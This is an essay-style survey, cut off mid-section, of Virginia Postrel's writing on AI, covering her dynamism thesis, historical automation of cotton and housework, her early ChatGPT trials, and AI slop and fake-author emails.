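# Virginia Postrel's Writing on Artificial Intelligence

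## Who Virginia Postrel is and what she has written about AI

Virginia Postrel is an American journalist and author who writes about technology, markets, design and the history of everyday things. She became editor of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, in 1989, later wrote columns for *The New York Times*, *The Atlantic* and Bloomberg, and has published four books. Her first, *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), divided people by their attitude to open-ended change instead of by left and right, a division people still use in arguments about technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) has never been her main subject. She has written one full-length magazine feature about it and otherwise discusses it in short newsletter posts, passing remarks and interviews. Many of those remarks draw on ideas she developed decades earlier when writing about other technologies.

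### Career and books

Postrel grew up in Greenville, South Carolina, studied English at Princeton and joined *The Wall Street Journal* as a reporter in 1982. She considered herself a libertarian when she took over *Reason*. By 2022, when The Dispatch profiled her in *Does the Future Face New Enemies?*, she preferred "classical liberal" because she thought American libertarianism had come to define itself by its opposition to the state. She has worked for herself since 2000, apart from three years on a half-time salary at *The Atlantic*.

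Her later books moved away from politics. In *The Substance of Style* (2003), she argued that people pay extra for how things look and feel because they get pleasure and meaning from it. *The Power of Glamour* (2013) presents a theory of glamour as persuasion that stirs longing by leaving out difficulties and flaws. *The Fabric of Civilization* (2020), a history of textiles as technology, had sold more than 52,000 copies by the end of 2025, making it her best seller by far. In October 2022 she became a contributing editor at *Works in Progress*, a London magazine about the history and prospects of progress, and she now writes its history column. She and the author Charles C. Mann host *Everyday Abundance*, a podcast launched in 2026 about the inventions behind activities such as brushing one's teeth and doing laundry. The Abundance Institute, a small organization based mostly in Utah, funds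 the podcast and also ran a conference on AI and music from which Postrel has since drawn examples.

### Dynamism and stasism

The argument of the 1998 book began with an article for the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day, in April 1990. Postrel read the theorists of the environmental movement and found, she told The Dispatch, that many of them idealized a world that never changed. They reasoned that nature settles into a stable equilibrium and that human society should do the same. Postrel later learned that the ecology was wrong, but she objected at the time because she had grown up around Southern poverty and did not want it kept in place. She called the ideal stasis and its opposite dynamism.

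Dynamism is the view that progress comes from decentralized experiment and feedback. In the interview *Celebrating Progress and Combating Complacency*, Postrel told Jon Hersey that progress is "essentially learning", which includes learning about the world, about what people want and about better ways of doing things. The process starts when somebody who knows a particular trade or place tries something new there. Other people buy it, copy it, complain about it or ignore it, and their response informs the next attempt. Postrel borrows a maxim from the engineering professor Henry Petroski, "form follows failure", to explain why this never ends. Even when a thing works exactly as its designer intended, its users notice what is wrong with it, so each improvement creates the dissatisfaction that drives the next. On this account, nobody can say in advance where progress will lead, and competition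 matters because it keeps a whole society from locking itself into one approach.

Stasism is her word for wanting to stop this process or decide in advance where it leads. Reactionaries want to return to a past that is usually partly imaginary. Technocrats, whom Postrel thinks more common, favour progress as long as it follows their plan. The categories cut across parties. In the 1990s she counted Pat Buchanan, on the nationalist right, and Ralph Nader, on the consumer-activist left, as stasists because both opposed free trade.

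Her best illustration of the technocrat is Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, who wanted France to lead the world in dyeing. His government paid scientists to study dyes and tried to spread what we would now call best practice by ordering dyers to follow set methods. It also wanted the dyers to find better methods. Postrel pointed out to Hersey that these two aims conflict, because a dyer who has to use the approved process cannot run the experiment that would reveal its faults.

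A second example, from an August 2022 interview about the book, shows what she would prefer to such orders. In the 1940s, American catalogue companies asked the government to define standard clothing sizes. The government did so but kept them voluntary, and brands soon drifted away from them. Postrel thinks shoppers gained, because two people of the same height and weight can have quite different proportions, and a market with many fit models will suit more shoppers than a market with one. So she objects less to standards in general than to compulsory ones that prescribe a method.

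Both cases are easy for her side to defend, though. A bad experiment in dyeing produces faded cloth, and the loss falls mostly on the people who made or bought it. Trial and error needs a further defence when a failed experiment injures bystanders or cannot be reversed, and the examples of dyes and dress sizes do not provide one. Postrel herself told The Dispatch that she now has a more nuanced understanding of the harm dynamism can do to people who lose their place and to communities that break up, and that she is still working out how to deal with it. She also named two questions that the 1998 book does not readily answer: redistribution, and how copyright should balance rewards for creators against the freedom to recombine their work. Both have since become central to disputes about AI.

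### Knowledge inside objects

Another idea in *The Future and Its Enemies* reads, in hindsight, as if it were about AI. Postrel describes how a baker's skill ends up in a bread machine. Someone first has to articulate the skill, which is hard, rare and well-paid work. Once the knowledge is built into something a factory can duplicate, it spreads cheaply to people who could never have baked the loaf themselves. A piano likewise contains more knowledge than any one person could hold. Postrel concludes that modern people live among "objects brimming with intelligence", and that this intelligence is the work of humans.

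She quoted the passage again on June 10, 2026, in the newsletter post that launched the podcast, *Everyday Abundance* (2026). Postrel did not mention AI in the post, though hundreds of millions of people were by then using language models, which also let people use knowledge that others have and they lack. She offered the bread machine as a reason to appreciate ordinary things and, if anything, was using the idea to draw attention away from AI. Two months later, in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel* (2026), she complained to the policy writer Brink Lindsey that people discuss AI and computers "as if that's the only technology in the world".

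A reader who applies the passage to language models is therefore making their own comparison, and the fit is imperfect. In Postrel's example, a person puts the knowledge into words before it goes into the machine, whereas a language model learns patterns from text, many of which nobody ever spelled out as instructions. A bread machine also reliably makes bread, while a chatbot may give an answer that reads well but is wrong.

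### The Bloomberg years, 2011 to 2022

Postrel joined Bloomberg's opinion section in May 2011 and left in October 2022. Her columns from this period that are most relevant to AI are mainly about automation. For instance, *Lessons From a Slow-Motion Robot Takeover*, from February 2018, describes the decades it took machines to take over the cotton harvest. Three weeks later she wrote about lasers that give new jeans a worn look. No title or summary in her lists of articles for the first and third quarters of that year mentions AI. When she praised "permissionless innovation" in a December 2016 column, her examples were Airbnb and the meal-kit company Blue Apron.

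Postrel mentions AI by name in a March 2020 column on the 4.5 million Americans who bathe, dress and feed elderly and disabled people for a living. She asked why such necessary work pays so badly. A year has 8,760 hours, so round-the-clock care at $11 an hour costs $96,360 before room, board or medicine. Families and Medicaid, the public insurance programme that covers about half of long-term care, could not afford much more. She argued that wages could rise substantially only if caregivers became more productive, as spinners did once machines multiplied the thread each worker could make.

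Postrel discusses AI in one paragraph of the column, as a possible remedy. A start-up called Cherry Home was selling a monitoring system that learned to tell a resident's normal behaviour from signs of trouble such as a fall, restless sleep or confusion. The system alerted a monitoring centre, which could call a relative or an ambulance. It could also show stick figures instead of video to protect privacy. "In theory", Postrel wrote, such systems would let people stay at home without an aide always present. She cited no trial and no figures on hours saved, so the column establishes the economic problem much better than the remedy.

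She reprinted the column in August 2022 in a newsletter post, *Who would want a robot caregiver?*, and added that she suspects many old people would not prefer human company to a robot. Designers of care robots tend to assume they would, so they give the robots jokes and a friendly manner. Postrel's parents, then in their eighties, did not want a stranger in the house to see them at their most vulnerable, and she herself would choose "a robot that acts like a helpful appliance". Her evidence is one family, but she typically argues this way, starting from a want that experts have overlooked and asking what product would meet it.

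### The newsletter, and the end of the column

Postrel had started the newsletter on Substack that spring, and by summer she was using it to comment on newer kinds of AI. On August 6, 2022, she reported that the company DeepMind was releasing predicted structures for some 200 million proteins, up from nearly a million. She expected large effects on medicine and agriculture but said it remained to be seen what would come of the data. In the same post she admitted that an AI-written letter to the economist Glenn Loury had fooled her completely, and that she dreaded having to look out for AI-written student papers. On October 8 she described her experiments with image generators and said she was leaving Bloomberg, which wanted a smaller group of frequent contributors, while she wanted to write at greater length.

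Three weeks later, in *Ambition and the Meanings of Success*, she wrote that she had dropped out of "the columnist game" and no longer cared to comment on current events. Columns are ephemeral, she wrote, and the more an issue matters, the less a columnist can affect it. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after that post, on November 30, 2022. Postrel had begun writing about generative AI before most of the public had heard of it, but she gave up her regular column just before it became a major technology story. She has not responded to every new model or bill, and her silence on one should not be taken as a position.

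### The Reason feature of 2024

Some of Postrel's writing since 2022 appeared outside the newsletter. *The Future of AI Is Helping Us Discover the Past* (2024), written for the June 2024 issue of her old magazine, describes how historians were using AI. She opens with the embarrassing results from Google's image generator, which had just produced African Vikings and Asian Nazi soldiers. She then turns to tools that, she argues, give historians a chance at "a richer, more accurate view of history".

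Some of Postrel's examples are stronger evidence than others. Benjamin Breen, a historian at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote prompts that had ChatGPT simulate the plague year 1348. His students played a traveller in Damascus, an apothecary in Paris or a councillor in Pistoia, then wrote papers on the simulation's accuracy. Breen had never seen students so engaged. Postrel calls the exercise a triumph, but her only evidence is his impression, with no comparison class.

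Postrel's research examples are stronger. Katherine McDonough and a team of computer vision scientists built MapReader, software that cuts digitized maps into small squares and identifies which ones contain features such as buildings or railways. The team matched the results with British census records. Historians had assumed that poorer people lived beside noisy rail yards because they had nowhere better to go, but the team found that many of them worked there and had a short walk to their jobs. Postrel's last example is the Vesuvius Challenge, a prize contest to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of 79 CE had turned to charcoal. Three students won $700,000 for using machine learning on X-ray scans to recover about 2,000 characters, roughly 5 percent of one scroll.

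Much of the article's most quotable language comes from her sources. Steven Lubar, a historian at Brown University, distinguished a machine, which runs by itself, from a tool, which extends what a person can do. Postrel herself concluded that historians still need to know their subject and check the output. Some of the limits she listed, such as trouble with old handwriting, describe the models of spring 2024. *Reason* also published an audio edition, read by a synthetic voice trained on that of its editor, Katherine Mangu-Ward.

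### Since 2025

Of the ten pieces on Postrel's list of articles from June 2024 to April 2026, only the *Reason* feature has AI in its title. The others deal with subjects such as disposable diapers, self-checkout and early television. She has also written about AI in her newsletter, including *AI Slop and Human Play* in September 2025 and a February 2026 post on AI-written emails from people posing as admiring fellow authors. She uses AI in her research as well. For the diaper column, she had Claude, Anthropic's model, write the code for an interactive map of American plumbing. She learned from the map that more than 35 percent of North Carolina households lacked full plumbing in 1960, the year she was born.

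Some of her most direct statements come from an interview with Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and the August 2026 conversation with Lindsey, which covers jobs, education and public pessimism about AI. These statements carry less weight than a published argument because she is thinking aloud, often in reply to someone with a thesis of his own. In the conversation with Lindsey, she made a prediction about colleges but said she hates to make predictions.

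A search for Virginia Postrel's name together with AI may well lead to *Virginia Postrel — On AI*, on the website You On AI. It looks like a book about her ideas, with ten chapters and a biography, but a language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, generated it as a simulation of her pattern of thought. A notice at the top says that Postrel neither wrote nor endorsed it. Because the text mixes real details of her career with the model's own elaborate theory of AI and attributes made-up quotations to her, none of it is evidence of what she thinks.

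## Automation and jobs: the argument from cotton and housework

Postrel formed her view of machines and jobs years before ChatGPT, mostly by studying cloth. While researching *The Fabric of Civilization*, she wrote several Bloomberg columns on whether robots will "take all our jobs", which she called an "always-popular question" in the 2018 blog post *The Fabric of Civilization: A Robot Roundup*. Her fullest answers are a February 2018 column on the cotton harvest and a March 2021 column on women's work. In both, she argues that labour-saving machines raise the general standard of living. In the cotton column, she adds that they arrive slowly and leave some people worse off. Historians and economists have since complicated some of her best examples.

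### The cotton harvest

For *Lessons From a Slow-Motion Robot Takeover* (2018), Postrel rode in the cab of a $700,000 cotton stripper with Rodney Terry, who farms 6,000 acres near Lubbock, Texas. The machine harvests eight rows at a time and every few minutes drops a plastic-wrapped cylinder holding as much as 5,000 pounds of cotton. Terry can cover 100 to 120 acres a day, compared with 80 for the previous generation of equipment, which had to stop to empty its basket. The harvest now takes two people at a time, and he no longer hires half a dozen seasonal workers, who had become hard to find in West Texas.

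Dan Taylor, a retired farmer and cotton gin owner, told Postrel that on a good day the machine harvests as much as a thousand people once did by hand. His estimate is plausible, since *Rust and Boll*, journalist Dylan Matthews's history of the brothers who built an early mechanical picker, puts an average hand picker's day at about 100 pounds. At that rate, a thousand people would fill some twenty of Terry's cylinders. But most hand pickers had left the fields decades earlier, as Postrel points out, and the new machine replaced about six people on Terry's farm.

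Postrel asks why few farmers bought mechanical cotton harvesters until after the Second World War, though they were available in the 1920s. Drawing on the historian Donald Holley, she explains that farms still needed workers to hoe weeds and thin the young plants, so farmers saved little by replacing them at harvest. Chemical weedkillers removed that obstacle, but machines couldn't handle damp cotton, leaves and uneven ripening as hand pickers had. Gins had to install dryers because machine-harvested cotton holds more moisture. Farmers needed defoliants to keep leaves from contaminating the bales, and breeders had to develop shorter plants whose bolls opened together, so that one pass through the field was enough. Postrel concludes that production systems are more complicated than outsiders realize and that robots are adopted slowly, "at least until a certain point".

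Postrel counts former sharecroppers among those who gained from the mechanization of cotton farming. Picking and hoeing cotton were brutal work, and in the South a racial caste system kept many black labourers on the land. Mechanization helped to break that system. Her example is Dorothy Ngongang, a retired schoolteacher who, with her nine siblings, had missed months of school at a time to work in the fields. Ngongang's extended family had recently bought the land her parents once sharecropped.

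Postrel also acknowledges that mechanization pushed out the least able workers and left them without skills that anyone would pay for, and that the old cotton belt still includes some of the poorest places in the country. She cites a 2003 study by the economists Wayne Grove and Craig Heinicke, who found that after the war, mechanization did twice as much as higher wages elsewhere to move workers out of cotton. They also faulted the federal government for subsidizing mechanization without absorbing the costs to the people it harmed.

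This history makes her doubt that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would be an easy answer to technological unemployment. Government cheques can prevent destitution, she writes, but they can also encourage people to stay too long in declining towns. She cites no study, and the objection applies better to local aid than to a payment people could keep when they moved. Eight years later, when Lindsey suggested that Americans fear AI because they would not know what to do without work, Postrel answered that only intellectuals worry about that, and that other people want to know how they would pay the mortgage, the tuition and the medical bills. If she is right, money would solve more of the problem than she allowed in 2018.

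The column ends by turning from physical to mental work. "Today the enemy is mental tedium," Postrel writes, and computers do not get bored. Her examples are software that measures lymph nodes on batches of CT scans and robots that roll through Walmart checking for empty shelves and wrong prices. She thinks radiologists and shop workers have "better, more intrinsically human ways to use their work time", and expects few people to miss the tedious parts.

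Postrel later reissued the column in her newsletter, and the design magazine PRINT ran it as *Lessons From Cotton's Slow-Motion Robot Takeover*. In a new introduction, included in both versions, she calls technological unemployment "a perennial anxiety". She also added part of a 1928 magazine article by her great-grandfather Frank Inman, an Atlanta cotton broker. Inman reported that in 1926, farmers in the Texas Panhandle had a huge crop and too few pickers, so they built thousands of mule-drawn wooden sleds with long teeth that stripped the plants. Harvesting a bale by sled cost about two dollars, compared with about seventeen for the cheapest hand-picking. He predicted that farmers would eventually have to grow cotton suited to machines or stop growing it.

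### Women's work

In *How job-killing technologies liberated women*, Postrel applies the argument to work that was often unpaid. She takes the idea of machines as "engines of liberation" from a 2005 article by the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, and traces it through about eight centuries. Grinding enough corn by hand to make a day's tortillas for a family of six takes about five hours. When water mills took over grinding in medieval Europe, women had more time to spin. Spinning the wool for one pair of trousers still took about 110 hours, until machines sped up the work in the late 1700s. Steam-powered printing presses then enlarged the market for books and magazines, which let women such as Louisa May Alcott earn a living as writers.

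Postrel uses figures from sewing and laundry to show how much time machines saved. A good seamstress needed about 14 hours to make a shirt by hand and one hour with a sewing machine. A farm wife spent four hours washing a 38-pound load by hand and another four or five ironing it. With electrical appliances, she washed it in 41 minutes, ironed it in an hour and 45 minutes, and walked almost 90 percent fewer steps.

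Postrel concludes that "it's easy to create jobs by making work harder and slower", but that making it faster and easier creates wealth and freedom. The number of jobs a technology destroys is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does. She reissued the column in October 2025 with a new subtitle, "Progress is more than space adventures".

The argument is strongest for unpaid work, because a woman who spends three fewer hours at the washtub loses no income. Conversable Economist's *Dishwashers and the 24/7 Time Constraint* (2025) reports that American women's housework fell by 16 hours a week between 1965 and 2010. Machines don't explain the whole decline, since a married couple's combined total fell by only 11 hours, and husbands evidently took over some of the work. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who observed that a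 housewife in 1950 could produce alone what a housewife a century earlier had needed three or four helpers to produce. A less visible drawback was that appliances made hired help harder to justify, so part of the time they saved had been servants' time.

When paid work is automated, the people who save time may not be the ones who lose income, and hand spinning shows how much harm this can cause. Postrel describes the spinners' pitiful wages, the machines that multiplied their output and the independence that young women later found in New England's textile mills. She does not say what happened to the British women who had spun at home. The historian Ben Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. Nearly all were women, and many relied on spinning in months when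 farms had no work for them.

Schneider compared Arthur Young's travel accounts from around 1770, when women could find work almost everywhere, with the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to a government survey in the early 1830s. By then 34 percent of the parishes reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. The new factories could not replace the lost work, since even in 1851 they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys. Schneider stresses that the case is unusual because so many people spun and because the machines' productivity rose more than a hundredfold in 70 years. The machines did make cloth cheap, as Postrel says, but many of the women they displaced lived through decades of scarce work and were not compensated by the benefits their granddaughters received.

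Postrel's example of the sewing machine has better support. Philipp Ager and Davide Coluccia used census records to follow women in Massachusetts as the machine spread. According to Conversable Economist's 2026 summary of the research, poorer women in towns with clothing and shoe industries found more paid work, married later and had fewer children. Middle-class women in towns where a shop sold the machines married earlier and worked less for pay. Ager and Coluccia conclude in *Liberation Technology?* (2026) that household wealth and social norms shape how people use labour-saving machines, which can reinforce inequality. Their results support Postrel's view that the sewing machine widened women's choices, but give less support to the idea that it drew women in general towards careers and incomes of their own.

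### Sewing robots and laser-worn jeans

Postrel has also forecast how automation will change clothing manufacture. Her website's list *Articles 2016* summarizes her June 2016 column, *Robots Are the New Seamstresses*, as saying that low-wage sewing in faraway countries was "going the way of the typing pool". She thought cheap industrial robots and cameras would soon automate even the simplest sewn goods. In *Laser-Worn Levi's Are the Start of Something Big* (2018), she described a laser that fades a pair of jeans in less than a minute, a job that hundreds of factory workers had done with sandpaper. She expected most clothing manufacture to return to high-wage countries "within a decade or two" (by 2028 at the earliest), with "many fewer employees".

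These columns complicate the later one on women's work, in which Postrel praises the garment industry for giving generations of women, "from the Lower East Side to Vietnam", their first step out of poverty. Three years earlier, she had expected automation to remove that step. In a conversation that became The National's *Automation and technology could reshape global clothing industry*, she said textiles and clothing would no longer give poor countries their well-established path to industrialization. So shoppers and manufacturers in California might benefit while young women in Bangladesh, who could hardly take the new jobs in California, were harmed. Postrel noted the economist Dani Rodrik's worry about countries that become service economies without industrializing first, but did not answer it.

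### Why the cotton picker was late

Postrel told Lindsey in August 2026 that AI's effect on work will "happen slowly" and "be complicated", as she had said of robots eight years earlier. The cotton example supports her prediction only if AI faces similar obstacles.

Matthews also attributes the delay to cheap hand labour. Analysts at the manufacturer International Harvester calculated that a machine would pay for itself once farmers had to pay pickers more than about $2.50 per hundred pounds. In Mississippi the rate was 57 cents in 1940. It nearly doubled the next year, as the draft and the war factories took workers away, and reached $2.80 in 1948. Machines then spread fast. Pickers harvested all of Louisiana's cotton by hand in 1948 and less than 0.05 percent by 1972. Inman's story about the sleds fits this explanation, since Texas farmers who ran short of labour improvised a crude harvester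 within a season.

An AI subscription costs much less than an office worker's salary, so cheap labour is unlikely to protect office jobs as it protected cotton picking. Developers also don't have to build a factory and ship a heavy machine to each customer. But the other obstacle, which Postrel emphasizes, may still apply. A company that wants software to handle insurance claims has to give it access to records, decide who checks its decisions and settle who is liable for mistakes. Postrel has not made this comparison, but it naturally extends her account of dryers and defoliants. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes a compatible view of the pace of change. He argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects radically different jobs and a great deal of adaptation.

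But cotton workers had time to leave before the machines arrived, which office workers may not get. In the 1930s the government paid planters to grow less cotton, and many planters dismissed their tenants. The share of Mississippi Delta cropland that tenants farmed fell from 82 percent in 1930 to 58 percent in 1940, before any company was selling mechanical pickers in quantity. War work then drew away many of the remaining workers. Matthews therefore thinks the machines reached fields that were already largely empty, and that this is why the mass misery predicted in the 1930s never came. Grove and Heinicke's finding that machines pushed out more workers than wages drew away concerns the postwar years, so it may describe the people who were still there. In both accounts, some of the workforce had already left when the machines arrived, whereas AI is reaching offices while the whole workforce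 is still in place.

### When the machine can do the next job too

In all of Postrel's examples, people moved on to work that the new machine could not do. A water mill could not spin thread, and a cotton picker could not build cars in Detroit. Matthews concedes that readers who expect AI to match people at everything will dismiss the comparison for this reason. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that if AI can do everything a person can do, and do it better, then it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will remain. Theahura thinks no task is safe in principle, because developers can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

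Cases like cotton can neither refute nor confirm this, because none of them involved such a machine. The economist Paul Krugman has cautioned against using examples of job destruction in one industry to predict overall employment, and that applies to hopeful examples as much as to alarming ones.

Postrel thinks work will shift towards "things where people's physical presence is important". The examples she gave Lindsey included concerts, personal trainers, massage and a nephew who makes high-end furniture and uses AI to run the business. Some of these jobs look durable because the customer is paying for a person, but others look less so. Care for the elderly is also physical work, and Postrel would prefer a robot for it.

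Postrel could also reply, as a dynamist, that progress is open-ended. Nobody in 1900 could have listed the jobs of 2000, so being unable to name the jobs of 2050 proves little. She has not used this argument against the objection about AI, and it would answer only part of that objection. It is a good reason to expect new wants, but it does not show that people will satisfy them better or more cheaply than machines.

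### Radiologists, press releases and the evidence of 2026

The radiologist example depends on a distinction between tasks and jobs. Software takes over the measuring, and the radiologist keeps the job and spends the time on something better. Whether radiologists keep their jobs depends largely on demand. If faster readings lead doctors to order more scans, hospitals may need as many radiologists as before, but if the number of scans stays the same they will need fewer. Postrel gave no figures for scans or radiologists, so the example illustrates what she hoped for but doesn't show that it was likely. Her evidence on shelf scanning is weaker still, because the man who told *Technology Review* that shop workers "instantly become the advocates for the robot" was the chief business officer of Bossa Nova, which made the robot.

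Her distinction has held up reasonably well for AI at work so far. In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggested that AI would take over many tasks within jobs, though perhaps not the jobs themselves. Even Brian Merchant, a persistent critic of the AI companies, agrees that AI has not replaced tens of millions of workers. But in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) says it is "mostly making them miserable", and points to a report from the jobs site Glassdoor on workers' increasingly negative views of AI. If that is typical, it is a problem for Postrel's promise of relief from tedium. An employer decides how to use the hours a machine saves, and may fill them with more work or with checking the machine's output, which can also be tedious.

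A job market that is healthy overall can also hide serious losses in particular occupations. Employers can shrink a department without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave, which hurts applicants who would otherwise have been hired. Hand spinners' losses were similarly hard to see because many of them still had some work, but less of it and in fewer months of the year. Schneider writes that most economic historians have ignored their unemployment, partly because women pieced together many different jobs, which left fewer records.

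By 2026 Postrel expected AI to do more than change people's tasks. This went further than her 2018 column, in which the radiologist stayed employed. Lindsey predicted that AI would automate much of the middle and lower end of office work, and Postrel tended to agree about the low-productivity jobs. Her example was people who "grind out endless stupid press releases", and she said she had contempt for the jobs but not for the people in them. She disagreed with Lindsey's view that AI would mainly widen inequality, and expected the "winners and losers" to be less predictable. A Grammy-winning producer had told her that black musicians from the cities were embracing tools that people at Princeton were worrying about.

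She also offered some evidence that workers might not miss the office. About twenty years earlier, the owners of a clean and fairly quiet furniture factory near Dallas had told her that they could not recruit their immigrant workers' children, who preferred to work at Target for less money because it was more sociable and less regimented. But those young people had chosen lower pay, while a publicist whose job disappears may have to accept it and would still have a mortgage to pay, which Postrel thinks is people's real worry.

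## Generative AI and creative work

Postrel tried AI tools on her own trade before she wrote much about them. She asked ChatGPT for poetry within about two weeks of its release, and for journalism and statistics a few months later. By 2025 she was arguing more broadly that AI will make routine writing almost worthless and help people who have knowledge or ideas of their own, but that it cannot play.

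### Her own trials

In her first trial, in December 2022, Postrel asked ChatGPT for a poem about Bill Gates in the style of Tennyson's "Ulysses". Tennyson's poem is in blank verse, which is unrhymed iambic pentameter (ten-syllable lines with a stress on every second syllable). ChatGPT's poem rhymed. When she asked it what blank verse was, it said that blank verse has no regular rhythm and then that it must be in iambic pentameter. Each time she pointed out a mistake, it apologized and wrote nearly the same poem. She published the whole exchange as *To Fail Beyond the Sunset...*, which ends with her telling the program to read more Tennyson.

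In March 2023, Postrel asked a new edition of ChatGPT to write a column in her style about Joe Biden's aviator sunglasses. She had just finished her own column on the subject for *Foreign Policy*. In *I'm Still Better than a Robot*, she judged that the result "isn't a bad generic column" and could fill plenty of space on the internet, but it did not sound like her. She thought her own column was better researched and more interesting.

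*Foreign Policy* published Postrel's column, and she printed an excerpt from ChatGPT's in *The Most Misnamed Generation* (2023), so readers can compare the two. Both connect Biden's glasses with nostalgia. ChatGPT's column says they reflect "nostalgia for a simpler time", when the world looked to America for leadership, before turning to the responsibilities of office. Postrel begins with *Vanity Fair* critic Erin Vanderhoof, who thought the glasses showed why Biden disappointed young people, since he had chosen an accessory six decades earlier and stuck with it. Postrel replies that much of the electorate found this continuity appealing. She then compares the glasses with Donald Trump's MAGA hats, which also recall the triumphs of the 20th century, and argues that the glasses do so "without the sense of loss". A reader could dispute that argument, but would find it hard to dispute anything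 in ChatGPT's column because it mostly praises Biden and his glasses.

The comparison supports her verdict on that column, but it was a small test. Postrel gave the model one short prompt and no research, and she was judging her own work against its output. The sunglasses column did not mention glamour, although she had written a book about it. The 2026 imitation of her on You On AI does use ideas from her books, with chapters on dynamists and stasists and on aesthetic sensibility. Still, it is easier to copy a writer's vocabulary than her decision to look up Vanderhoof's article and argue with it.

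That month, Postrel also complained that ChatGPT had saved her no time on research for a post about ageing in Japan. She had asked it for the share of various national populations over 80 since 1920, but she could not tell whether it had made the figures up, so she had to look for them in the cited sources. She added that it seemed to have got them wrong. Checking statistics requires tracing them to their sources, which was the work she had hoped to avoid, whereas a reader can judge a bland column just by reading it.

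The plumbing map that Postrel announced in April 2026 avoided much of this problem because it used census data. Faulty code could still put a wrong figure on the map, and she does not say how she checked it, but anyone can compare a state's figure with the published one. Her choice of task, as well as three years of progress in the models, therefore probably contributed to her better experience. She still found faults in other tools. When she gave the image generator Ideogram a novel's real cover to copy, it produced a different one.

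### Routine writing and the demand for designers

Five days after the Tennyson post, Postrel published *Routine Writing Is About to Be Free*. "Insight and beauty are still rare, but serviceable prose isn't," she wrote. She expected ChatGPT to destroy the value of mediocre writing and perhaps increase the rewards for excellent writing. She had 28 student papers to grade, and thought a bot could already write the kind that earns an inflated B. She suggested that students might learn more by starting from generated prose and improving its ideas, facts and style.

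She also described a talk by Don Allen Stevenson III, a former DreamWorks artist, who used ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Dall-E 2. The pictures were too crude for a finished film, but they let one person try out scenes that would have cost too much to draw by hand. Postrel concluded that for both pictures and prose, "the true shortage is thinking".

Postrel used graphic design as a precedent for generative AI. Many people once made a living by laying out pages and choosing typefaces, until ordinary software could do both. Menus, websites and wedding invitations then improved, so a client who wanted to stand out needed something better. Putting designers' skills into everyday software, she wrote, had "just raised the ante". When her friend Shikha Dalmia was launching a newsletter and showed her some logos made with easily available tools, Postrel found them passable but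 not distinctive and advised her to hire a professional. In March 2023 she noted a CNBC report that graphic design topped the list of in-demand skills on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and could pay up to $145 an hour.

That may well be how it happened, but a ranking from one marketplace is weak evidence. It does not show how many layout artists lost their livelihoods or what an ordinary designer earns. It also came too early to show much about image generators, which can offer a client twenty ideas in a few minutes, whereas layout programs left the idea to the designer. Designers gained from the earlier software because professional work still looked clearly better than what anyone could make at home, and they will gain from the new tools only if that remains true.

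### Slop, spam and fake authors

Postrel brought these thoughts together in *AI Slop and Human Play* (2025), where she defines slop as AI-generated content that is "poorly executed, generally annoying, notably inauthentic, and overly abundant". In *AI in writing*, Welty quotes a similar definition from Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year for 2025. That definition covers low quality, large quantity and the use of AI, but not inauthenticity.

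Some critics fear that AI will drown out human creativity with junk, and others fear that it will compete with human creativity successfully. Postrel largely accepts the second prediction. She calls herself "enough of a snob" to think AI can replace much of what people call creativity, and says nobody has an inalienable right to be paid for "routine brain work". That is a fair point about rights, but many writers support themselves with routine work while they learn to do something better. Her suggestion for students might replace some of that practice, but it would not replace the income.

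Postrel answers the first fear by comparing slop to spam. Around 2000, spam threatened to make email nearly useless, until programmers developed Bayesian filters. These filters count how often each word occurs in messages that users have already sorted into spam and wanted mail, then combine the counts to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. People had to install the first filters themselves, but email services now include them. Postrel suspects that an AI agent will eventually identify and remove slop in much the same way.

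Five months later, in *A Plague of Mysterious, AI-Written Emails from "Fellow Authors"* (2026), Postrel reported getting an admiring note from a supposed novelist every other week or so. "J.K. Rowling" praised the way *The Fabric of Civilization* connects Minoan wool exports with binary code. A fake Neal Stephenson wrote to the children's author Rebecca Stead about the shifting perspectives in one of her novels. Stead told Postrel that her inbox was "a misery of false flattery". In the notes Postrel printed, the supposed novelists did not ask for money, and neither she nor the real Stephenson knew what the senders wanted. One of her readers suggested a slow con, in which friendly conversation leads to a request for money or access to a bank account. The Common Reader's *AI Targets Writers and Editors* describes a similar email, supposedly from the director of the Hay Festival, with an accurate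 and detailed account of the recipient's book.

The comparison with spam doesn't fit these emails well. Older spammers sent the same message to millions of people, and the repetition helped filters learn to recognize it. A language model can word every message differently and tailor it to the recipient at almost no cost. It can also fake the detailed knowledge of a book that used to show the sender had read it. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) reports a sharp increase in such promotional emails and considers them worse than mass mailings because they are "fundamentally dishonest".

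A filter could still use other clues, such as the improbable Gmail address on the "Rowling" note, which did not fool Postrel. But a real reader's first letter to an author, if it is full of praise and comes from a free account, looks much like the fakes. A filter strict enough to stop the fakes might also remove the letters an author would most like to get. Postrel is probably right that people will build filters for slop, but spam filters had years of nearly identical messages to work with, and the fake letters got past hers shortly after she had called spam "rarely a problem today."

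### Three projects

Postrel's more hopeful claim is that AI lets people with deep knowledge of a subject make things they could not have made before. "Humans plus AI can do things that neither can accomplish alone," she writes, and offers three examples.

Locunity, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, uses AI to turn recordings of council and zoning meetings into news. Postrel reported that the company was counting on people with a financial interest in local decisions to pay for a well-organized newsletter. Once it had enough subscribers in an area, it planned to add a human reporter for more enterprising stories.

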